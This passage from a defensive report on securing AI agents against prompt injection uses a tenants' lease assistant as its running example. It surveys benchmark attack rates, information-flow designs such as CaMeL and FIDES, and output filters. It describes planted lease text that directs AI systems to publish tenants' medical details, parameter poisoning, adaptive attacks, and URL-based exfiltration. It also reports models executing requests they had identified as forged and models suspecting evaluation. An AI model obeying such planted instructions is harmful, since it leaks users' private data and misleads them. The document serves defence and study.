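| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | Attempts per scenario; adaptation; safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's test of indirect injection by an automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% | Rate after repeated attempts; safeguards |
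| GPT-5.6 Sol, same OpenAI test | Average per query | 3.77% | The same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% | Safeguards; whether later attempts built on earlier ones |

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the passage of Anthropic's system card that contains the benchmark figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same passage, the best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The browser result is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

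Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But the same summary says the model is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% before. The attack success rate is therefore 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both Astra's training and this test, so Astra may do less well against attackers that use other methods. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages for GPT-5.6 describe results in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in actual use. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also show why 0.21%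 from one developer and 0.2% from another shouldn't be treated as equal. The tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

The closest comparisons for Google's models are older. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in Jain and colleagues' benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for a group of models that includes Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Neither result is a fair guide to a current Gemini model, so a group that wanted to use one would have to start with that model's system card and run its own tests.

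The setting can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attacks failed in a restricted programming environment with no extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures don't apply directly to the tenants' assistant, which works in a different setting, reading leases and posting to a forum.

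Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

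### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

This formula gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

The same formula shows how much a clean test record proves. Suppose a model resists all of 1,000 independent attacks. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

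(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximation, which is about 2.3% for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios if each counts as one independent trial. Even a 0.3% chance of success isn't negligible at scale. If a letting agency put a clause with that chance into 300 leases, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%, again assuming independence.

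Real attempts are rarely independent, and the error can go either way.

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Against Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt, from which the formula predicts a 63% success rate after 100 attempts. The actual overall rate would be about 10%, because the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario and never in the others. An operator whose application is the weak scenario would still almost certainly be compromised.

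The formula underestimates attackers' success when they learn from earlier attempts. Opus 4.6 had a first-round rate of 0%, so the formula would predict 0% after any number of rounds, but the measured rate reached 7.9%. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of learning directly in three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts per battle. Attackers that could consult their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while those that could not won none of 36.

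Copies of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. When the same team replayed successful sequences of attacks, 67% worked again on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% worked on other models. So if the letting agency's 300 leases all contain the same clause and go to the same assistant, there will probably be either no disclosures or a great many, rather than one or two. Changing the model might stop a clause that has been working, or let through one that used to fail.

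Copies also distort the group's own tests. If it tries ten wordings 100 times each and all 1,000 runs fail, it has good evidence about those ten wordings. But the test is closer to ten trials than to 1,000 as evidence about the next wording a landlord might use, and the upper bound for ten trials is about 26%. The group would learn more from 100 different wordings, preferably written by people who know how the assistant works and can revise after each failure. The tests should use invented members and a copy of the forum with no real readers.

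For its assistant, the group should probably choose a model against which few attacks succeed even after many attempts, and mark every document as untrusted. A detector is worth adding only if it rarely flags genuine leases. To judge whether these defenses are enough, the group can multiply the expected number of attacks by their success rate. This gives the average number of successful attacks, even when attempts aren't independent. If members upload 2,000 documents a year, one in 100 contains a planted instruction and 2% of those work, the group can expect 0.4 successful attacks a year, or one every two and a half years, which is still too many if each one could publish a medical history.

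## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

The tenants' group can assume that planted text will sometimes deceive even a resistant model, and let fixed software decide which actions that text can influence. The software tracks where each piece of text came from and applies a rule for what each tool may do with it, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes the result as a guarantee that the set of permitted actions stays the same however the model behaves.

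The model's own suspicion cannot replace such a limit. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models carried out a request after stating that the claim behind it was forged. In one fully logged run, 25 of 509 executions came with such a statement in the same response. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not carry out the request once they detected the forgery.

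### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is probably the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two older ideas. One is Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. The other is the long-standing computer security practice of labelling data and checking the labels before the data goes anywhere.

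Suppose a member uploads her lease and types "read my lease and post its notice deadline to my thread".

1. A planning model receives her request and the list of tools, but not the lease. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
lease = read_document("lease")
deadline = extract("deadline for giving notice", lease, type=Date)
post_reply(thread=my_thread, text="Notice deadline: " + deadline)
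```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the lease and labels the text with its source (a document from outside) and its permitted readers (the member).
3. A second model, the extractor, receives the lease and the question. It has no tools. It returns a date, which the interpreter stores under the name "deadline" without showing it to the planner.
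4. The interpreter labels the date as something that came from the lease. The thread has a different label, because it came from the member, who had it open when she typed her request.
5. Before the interpreter calls the posting service, it runs a policy, a small Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". The group's policy might require that the thread come from the member and that anything from a document be a single date or amount.

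A stricter policy that kept everything in private documents off the forum would block the post she asked for. Sharing the one date is reasonable because she asked for that before the landlord's text could influence anything.

Suppose the landlord has planted a sentence telling AI systems to report a later deadline and to publish the tenant's circumstances in a different thread. The extractor may obey the sentence, but it can return only a date. If it returns 31 July instead of 30 June, the program posts the wrong deadline, and the tenant may give notice too late. The planted sentence can't change which thread the program posts to, because that value never passes through the extractor. It can't add a tool call either, because nothing the extractor returns becomes part of the program. The program also never opened her doctor's letter, so it has no information about her illness to publish.

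Much of this protection depends on restricting the answer to a narrow type. A date within a ten-year range can carry at most log₂ 3,652, or about 11.8 bits, but a free-text answer could carry the whole letter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of the same two-model split without labels, in which the extractor receives some private notes as well as an email. A planted instruction makes the extractor quote the notes in its answer, and the plan then sends them out.

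The destination is safe only if it comes from the member. If she had asked the assistant to email the deadline to the address given in the lease, the landlord would control where it went. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case in which the extractor takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address still has its untrusted label when the program tries to send the message, so a policy can refuse it at that point. The policy would also refuse an honest address from such an email, because it would have the same label.

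CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request came from the member, that the labels and policies are right, and that the interpreter has no bugs. It also does not cover side channels, which reveal information through an agent's behaviour instead of its messages. If a program posts a reply only when the doctor's letter mentions a long illness, anyone who sees the reply learns something about the letter, even if the reply's text is harmless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

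### Five other designs

The simplest design gives the model a fixed menu of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. The model reads the member's question and chooses one complete action from the menu, such as "show the page on deposits". Software carries out the action and shows the member the result. The model never reads the page, so nothing on the page can influence it.

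With plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this as a defence against injection. The fixed list protects the sequence of steps but not the values passed between them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes the same gap in designs that only separate the planner from the model that reads outside text. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to close that gap.

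FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner work step by step and tracks labels as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. Confidentiality is a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people in both sets may read the result:

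{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dan} = {Ben, Chloe}.

Two rules then cover most cases. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data determined it. Data may go to a channel only if everyone in the channel's audience is permitted to read it (R ⊆ S, where R is the audience and S is the set of permitted readers).

FIDES stores an untrusted document under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. If the document itself entered the planner's context window, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the useful tools would stop working. To learn about the contents, the planner can ask an isolated model that may only answer yes or no, or pick from a short list. A policy can accept such an answer because it is too short to contain an instruction.

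*Progent* (2025) describes a system in which software checks every tool call against rules for that tool. A rule might let the agent use the posting service only in one thread and only for texts under 500 characters. The operator can write the rules, but the paper also describes prompts that make a language model write them for each request and consider after each tool result whether to change them.

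Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent running without supervision have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers actions such as deleting files. An agent may switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if no attack can connect all three. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private files.

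| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Outside text can't affect the choice of action | Every item on the menu is safe; results never return to the model | Anything off the menu, or that needs the model to read a document |
| Plan-then-execute | Outside text can't add or reorder tool calls | The request is genuine; software holds the plan fixed | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
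| CaMeL | The same, and no tool receives a value that the policy forbids | Labels, policies and interpreter are correct; no side channels | The same, and actions whose critical values must come from a document |
| FIDES | Data can't flow directly to a place that the policy forbids | Labels and policies are correct; no side channels | Actions with consequences that depend on untrusted free text |
| Progent | No tool call falls outside the current rules | The rules are tight enough, and attackers can't influence changes to them | Legitimate calls that the rules didn't anticipate |
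| Rule of Two | An attack can't connect untrusted text, private data and an outside effect | The operator has classified every tool and data source correctly | Unsupervised tasks that need all three |

### What protection costs in completed tasks

All these designs sometimes block legitimate work. Tests of three of them measured how much they block, but the test conditions were very different. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report one of the two results for CaMeL in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, using a benchmark they built on AgentDojo's simulated settings.

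| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the design | Tasks completed, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3 | No successful injections with CaMeL | 84% and 77% |
| CaMeL | Wang and colleagues' 144 cases, with Qwen3.6-27B | 93.06% and 0.69% | 90.28% and 43.75%, with no attack |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 152 injections and none | 84% and 50%, with no attack |
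| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1%, under attack |

The first row comes from Narisetty and colleagues' summary of CaMeL's own results, and the FIDES percentages are plain averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

FIDES's perfect score on AgentDojo is less impressive because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of data field in which the benchmark plants an injection. A real operator has no list of where injections will appear. The test does show that FIDES's policies work when the data is labeled correctly. With the policies switched off, FIDES let 21 injections through, so hiding text is not enough without enforcing them.

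Under the same policies, an ordinary agent completed 42% of tasks on average, 8 percentage points fewer than FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's advantage grew to 16 points. Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, which a current model would presumably do less often. Others were deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

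Of the two losses reported for CaMeL, 7 and 47 percentage points, only the smaller is tolerable. The two results come from different models and different tasks. Wang and colleagues built their cases around values that the agent has to find in outside data, which is where CaMeL's policies are most likely to block an action. An operator whose users mostly name the recipient or the amount themselves can probably expect a loss closer to 7 points.

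#### An attacker who knows about Progent

Detectors and trained models looked strong against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks then defeated most of them. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had tested designs such as CaMeL and FIDES mainly on fixed attacks too. They then tried an adaptive attack on Progent, targeting the language model that updates its rules. They planted text that presented the attacker's action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would widen the rules to permit it.

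| Setting | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Few attacks succeeded against Progent, but this is weak evidence that it works. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model, eight user tasks per setting and one handwritten attack template. The workspace result doesn't show whether Progent helped, because the undefended agent also ignored every injection there. The polite wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, in which case the low rate reflects a poor attack. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing similar security tools. Progent's own developers reported similar attack success rates,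 roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

The study did not test attacks that used only permitted actions. The clause in the lease was such an attack. It needed only an ordinary post in the thread the member had chosen, so a rule about threads and text length would have allowed it. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls, because a model wrote the rules and reconsidered them after each tool call.

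### The right tool with the wrong value

Wang and colleagues study parameter poisoning, an attack that changes one of the values in an agent's action but leaves the action itself alone. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a known supplier, and planted text supplies a different account number. Defences that look for unexpected actions do badly because the agent still calls the expected tool. MELON, which compares two runs of the agent, let 79.17% of these attacks succeed against Qwen3.6-27B. CaMeL let through one case in 144.

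The tenants' assistant could suffer the same attack without posting anything. The landlord's letter might state that this year's legal cap is 12%. The assistant needs the letter for the proposed rent, but it should take the cap from the housing ministry. If it uses the 12% in its calculation, an unlawful increase from €900 to €990 looks lawful. Labelling the whole letter as untrusted isn't enough, because the assistant must trust it for the proposed rent but not for the cap.

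Wang and colleagues' defence, AuthorityFlow, handles this by fixing in advance which source may determine which fact, based on the user's request and the tools' descriptions. Before each tool call, it traces every value back to the text that supports it and blocks the call if that source lacks permission. AuthorityFlow reduced attack success to 9.03% and still completed 82.64% of ordinary tasks, nearly twice CaMeL's share. But a language model does the tracing and checking, so 9.03% is a measured rate, not a guaranteed limit, and the tests didn't include attacks adapted to the defence.

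In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) focus on an action's destination, such as a recipient or account. They observe that tools usually return identities in dedicated fields, such as an email's sender, while planted instructions sit in free text, such as its body. In SPILLWAY's basic check, the software looks up any recipient or account that appears in tool results but not in the user's request, and admits it only if it came from a dedicated field and doesn't also appear in free text. The agent doesn't need a plan in advance, so it can decide each step after completing the last.

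Some legitimate requests fail this test, such as a request to send a report to an address in the meeting notes. A few fixed rules allow certain indirect references, and a small local model can approve some of the calls that were refused. A separate filter removes text that looks like an instruction, and the local model is never allowed to approve a target taken from the removed text.

With SPILLWAY, no injection from AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against any of three models in any of the four settings. The filter's rules include the exact tags this attack uses, which contributed to this result, though the lookup doesn't depend on them. Prepared texts from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6% of the time on average. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second per task.

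The lookup's guarantee depends on attackers writing only free text. An attacker who sends an email from their own address also controls the sender field, so the lookup could admit that address as a destination. The guarantee also covers only destinations, and Lim and colleagues explicitly exclude planted content that goes to a legitimate recipient. SPILLWAY would therefore not have stopped the disclosure in the member's own thread.

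### Somebody has to write the policies

A common objection is that these designs replace the problem of securing a model with the problem of writing correct rules. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sensible rule can both block legitimate payments and allow harmful ones. CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's payment tool roughly requires the recipient to come from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. If she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the policy checks the recipient but not the amount, so if the agent looks up the price online, planted text could inflate the payment.

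Having a model write a rule for each request avoids some of these mistakes, but attackers can target that model if it also reads tool results. Someone also has to write the labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats anything left unlabeled as trusted, so an operator should reverse that default.

The objection is most serious for general-purpose agents. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds fixed policies most practical where the possible actions and their arguments form a short, known list. The tenants' assistant meets this condition because only one of its four tools publishes anything, and only to one forum. Researchers can write that policy in an afternoon and have a colleague read it.

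No policy helps if the attack is in the member's own message. Every design that builds a plan treats what the user types as trusted, so a malicious "deposit checker" prompt that she copied from a Facebook group would go straight to the planner. A fixed menu is safer here because even a deceived model can only choose from it.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Xiang and colleagues also argue that fixed plans fail at much of the work people want agents to do. In their example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service whose address has changed. It can't finish unless it reads the error, finds the new address and revises its plan. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance because each test result determines the next step. A plan can contain branches for foreseeable problems, but then an attacker may be able to influence which branch the agent takes.

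Results on AgentDojo understate this drawback. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy. Costa and colleagues use a broader category, tasks in which the right actions depend on what the tools return, and their percentages imply about 20 of the 97. The share would surely be much higher for a programming agent.

Xiang and colleagues would let a language model judge proposed changes to a plan, but show it only a structured description of each change, not the raw text behind it. They accept that this gives up a complete formal guarantee. Nikolaou and colleagues make the more limited suggestion of checking a CaMeL program before any tool runs. Their software translates the program into a model of every path it could take and tests each path against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted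 source". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. This can help the planner fix a rejected plan, but the planner still hasn't read the documents.

The tenants' assistant can avoid most of the difficulty by stopping after it reads the landlord's letter. It tells the member what it found and waits for her next request, which starts a new plan. The landlord's text can then influence the assistant's actions only through her. This is slower than handling everything at once, and a false answer could still mislead her about what to ask for next.

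### Correct steps with a false result

None of these designs ensures that the date an agent posts is correct. The program that posted 31 July instead of 30 June opened the right document, asked the right question and posted to the right thread, as the member had requested. Labels can't separate the real deadline from the planted one, because both come from the same landlord's lease. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading text among the harms that remain even if such defences work perfectly, and note that CaMeL's developers did not aim to prevent it. Meta likewise says that its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answer.

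The group needs protection against both leaks and wrong answers. Tenants mostly want correct answers, and one who relies on a false deadline can lose her home, but nobody can take back a medical history once it has been published.

### A design for the tenants' assistant

The best choice seems to be a fixed menu of programs that the group writes itself, plus a separate extractor to read documents. This design uses CaMeL's division of labour without the planner that writes new programs. One model reads only the member's request and chooses a program. The extractor reads the member's documents and has no tools.

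| Program | What a model supplies | What the assistant may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule | A page from the fixed list, chosen before any document is open | Nothing |
| Answer a question about a document | Free text, which only the member sees | Nothing |
| Check a rent increase | The old rent, the new rent and the starting date, from the letter; the cap, from the ministry's page | Nothing |
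| Post a result | The choice of a sentence template, and the values for its blanks | The template with at most two amounts, one date and one verdict (lawful, unlawful or unclear) |

A model can still write the Python that calculates the rent, provided it does so before the letter arrives and the program passes in the numbers as values. The member's browser supplies the thread from the page she has open. The posting service builds the sentence itself and rejects any value that doesn't fit the sentence's blanks, so free text from a model never reaches the forum.

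In the earlier example, a member uploaded her lease and a doctor's letter to get a general answer about late fees. The program for posting a result opens only the lease. The extractor reads the clause in which the landlord demands her circumstances, but it can return only one of three verdicts. At worst, the clause changes the verdict from "unlawful" to "lawful". The verdict reveals to the forum at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits from the lease, which the landlord wrote anyway.

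The group can therefore guarantee that no text in an uploaded document can make the assistant post in another thread or publish a sentence that the group didn't write. This assumes that the programs and the posting service have no relevant bugs, that the browser reports the right thread, and that nobody later adds a template with a free-text blank. By Meta's rule, a session with an uploaded document still has all three properties whenever it can post, though the third is now limited to a few numbers and a verdict. Meta would have somebody confirm each post, which the member could do.

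CaMeL itself would handle more kinds of request, but the group would have to maintain an interpreter and a set of policies for programs it had never seen. FIDES suits agents that need to work step by step, which the assistant rarely needs to do. The group could easily add Progent's rules around the posting service as a second check, provided a person writes them and no model can change them.

The menu prevents the assistant from posting a free-form explanation. A member can still share one by copying the private answer and posting it under her own name, after checking what it reveals about her. Before building anything, the group can estimate how often questions will fall outside the menu by taking fifty past questions from the association's volunteers and counting how many fit one of the four programs. If many don't, the group can add another program, which takes longer than editing a prompt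 but gives a colleague something definite to check. The amounts, dates and verdicts still come from a model that may have misread the lease or been misled by a false statement in it, and the menu doesn't check whether they are right.

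## What output guardrails can and cannot guarantee

The fixed menu keeps a landlord's wording off the forum, but the assistant can still tell a member that her notice deadline is 31 July when it is really 30 June. A software output guardrail could catch some errors like this.

An output guardrail checks the text a model has written, and the software then delivers the text, blocks it or has the model generate another answer. Training, by contrast, makes the model less likely to write a harmful answer in the first place, while input screening examines what the model reads and a sandbox limits what its code can reach.

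A rule in the prompt is not an output guardrail in this sense, because the model has to apply it to itself. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes tests of such rules, for example an instruction to refuse any request to delete database records. The rules held for every model tested in four scenarios where the attacker typed the request directly. They worked only some of the time against an indirect attack, the kind a landlord's lease would contain.

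The check also has to finish before the member starts reading. Many chat services display an answer word by word, so a member could read most of a harmful reply before a check at the end blocked it. The tenants' assistant should hold back each reply until the check is complete, which means the member waits a few seconds longer.

### Four kinds of check

| Kind | Property it checks | Strongest claim it supports | Output that passes and still does harm |
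|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The form of the output | Every accepted output has the permitted form | A well-formed verdict of "lawful" on an unlawful rent increase |
| Exact rule | Whether the text matches a fixed pattern | No delivered text contains the pattern | A description of a member's illness in words that aren't on the list |
| Learned classifier | Whether the text resembles known examples of harm | The classifier caught a certain share of harmful texts in a test | A polite, confident answer that uses last year's rent cap |
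| Source check | Whether a source supports the answer | Every quotation appears word for word in the source it cites | An accurate quotation from a lease that misstates the law |

A schema is a description of the form an output must have, such as one date, at most two amounts and one verdict. Software can compare the finished output with the schema, or it can enforce the schema while the model writes, which is known as constrained decoding. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others:

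P′(x) = P(x) / Z for each permitted token x,

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose the next token should be the verdict. The model gives 60% to "it", the start of a long explanation, 30% to "unlawful" and 10% to "lawful". Only the verdicts are permitted, so Z is 0.4, and their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The explanation is now impossible, whatever the lease told the model to write.

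A schema that permits only firm verdicts can force the model to give one even when its explanation would have begun "it depends on when the tenancy started". This is a good reason to include "unclear" among the permitted verdicts. The software should also check the complete output, because a length limit can cut it off halfway through.

A schema gives little protection if one of its fields accepts free text. The field can have the right type and still contain a database command or web-page code that does damage when another program runs it. The receiving program therefore has to treat the value as data, as parameterised queries do.

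An exact rule compares the text with a fixed pattern, such as the characters of the forum token. It is quick and gives the same result every time, but a small change in the text can defeat it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that people get round lists of forbidden words by misspelling them in ways readers still understand.

A classifier trained on labelled examples scores the model's output much as a detector scores incoming text, and it has the same trade-off between missed harm and false alarms.

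Source checks give different assurances for quotations and paraphrases. Ordinary code can search a page for the exact words the assistant quotes, which guarantees that the quotation is genuine if the stored copy of the page is correct. When the assistant paraphrases, a second model has to judge whether the page supports the claim, so the check offers only a measured accuracy rate. Even a genuine quotation can mislead. If the ministry's page says that rent increases above 5% are unlawful unless the landlord has renovated the flat, the assistant could quote the first half and leave out the exception.

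### Filtering out a known secret

The strongest experimental case for output guardrails comes from a study of exact rules, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers put three secrets into a model's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second model tried to extract them, writing ten prompts per round and using the five that came closest to write new ones. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

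The team ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and a response that revealed all three secrets scored at least 0.9.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Complete leak by round 9 |
| Screening of the user's input | Score of 0.9 or more at round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Score of 0.9 or more at round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Score of 0.9 or more at round 84 |
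| Instructions ranked by priority | Score of 0.9 or more at round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Score of 0.9 or more at round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks, with a top score of 0.1 |
| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leaks in 500 rounds |

The output filter was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the standing instructions. In a further stress test, Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The total is unclear, since they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

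The perfect score is less surprising because the program that counted leaks searched for almost exactly what the filter blocked: the secrets, the bot's name and runs of seven or more words from the instructions. If the model had written the token backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrases and encoded text. The experiment therefore shows that the filter worked as coded, but it can't show how many secrets got out in another form. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

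When the other defences failed, the attacker had typically got almost nothing for many rounds, then extracted nearly everything in a single round. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst score in the first 25 rounds was 0.05, but it later reached 0.95. A group that tested its prompt for an afternoon could easily have stopped before the attack succeeded.

Newer models did no better without added defences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both revealed all three secrets with their normal safeguards on, GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds and Claude over the course of 300. Each model attacked a copy of itself, though, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker attacker.

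An exact-match rule works well for a token because the operator knows the string in advance and no legitimate reply needs to contain it. A random 40-character string will almost never appear by chance, so the rule causes almost no false alarms.

Legal advice has neither property. Nobody can list every wrong answer about rent in advance, and "you may withhold part of the rent" can be right for one tenant and ruinous for another. Paraphrased confidential information is just as hard to catch. "She hasn't worked since her operation" reveals what is in the doctor's letter without repeating any of its phrases. If the group blocked every word in the letter, the assistant could hardly write a sentence, and the member may have a good reason to ask about the letter.

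Even for a token, a filter should be the second line of defence. Deep and colleagues advise operators to keep secrets out of prompts, as the tenants' assistant does with its forum token. They also saw the attacker learn about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, even though the model never printed it. Blocked replies could give similar hints to someone making repeated guesses, so the software should end a session after two or three blocked replies.

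### Links and images that carry data out

As noted earlier, a deceived model can put part of a doctor's letter into an image's address, and the member's browser sends that text to an outsider's server when it loads the image. Messaging apps can leak data in the same way through ordinary links, because many of them fetch a linked page to preview its title and picture. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that when an agent writes to its user through such an app, a malicious link can send data out before anybody clicks on it. Willison (2024) describes the same risk in Slack and passes on a remedy: a program posting to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

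The association's forum may well generate previews. The tenants' assistant is safe from this because its sentence templates contain no links. If the group adds a link, the posting service should take the address from the fixed list of pages and never from the model.

Checking an agent's reply can't stop a leak that happened when the agent loaded a web address. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the titles and descriptions of web pages, which their test agent loaded automatically whenever a user mentioned a link. The agent sent private data to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs. Output checks missed 95% of the successful attacks because the reply to the user was harmless. Splitting the data across several requests also evaded simple filters that inspected one request at a time.

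The 89% figure is weak evidence about current models, because the agent in Lan and colleagues' experiment ran on a small open model with 7 billion parameters and had the private data directly in its context. But even with a stronger model, the reply would reveal no more about what the agent had sent elsewhere. Allowlists and checks on redirects worked considerably better than defences in the prompt.

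#### OpenAI's link safeguard

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard for addresses that ChatGPT loads by itself:

1. A separate crawler collects addresses from the public web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. Before the agent loads an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it.
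4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation.

OpenAI reasons that an address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. It considered a list of trusted sites too weak, because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click past them. When the safeguard detects that information from the conversation would go to an outsider, OpenAI can show the user that information before she decides whether to proceed.

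The safeguard aims to guarantee one property, which is that it stops the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself when fetching resources". OpenAI says it doesn't guarantee any of the following:

- that a page's content is trustworthy;
- that a site won't try to manipulate the user;
- that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions;
- that browsing is safe in every other respect.

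The word "quietly" matters too, since a user can approve a leak without realising it.

Even the one property holds only approximately. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the original flaw to OpenAI in 2023, calls the safeguard a significant improvement. But an agent that can choose among many public addresses can still reveal a little information through its choices, just as the tenants' page fetcher can, and OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Embrace The Red suggests making this leak harder by not letting the agent visit the same address twice in a session. The safeguard also works only in products whose developers have installed it, and an earlier version was missing from OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps.

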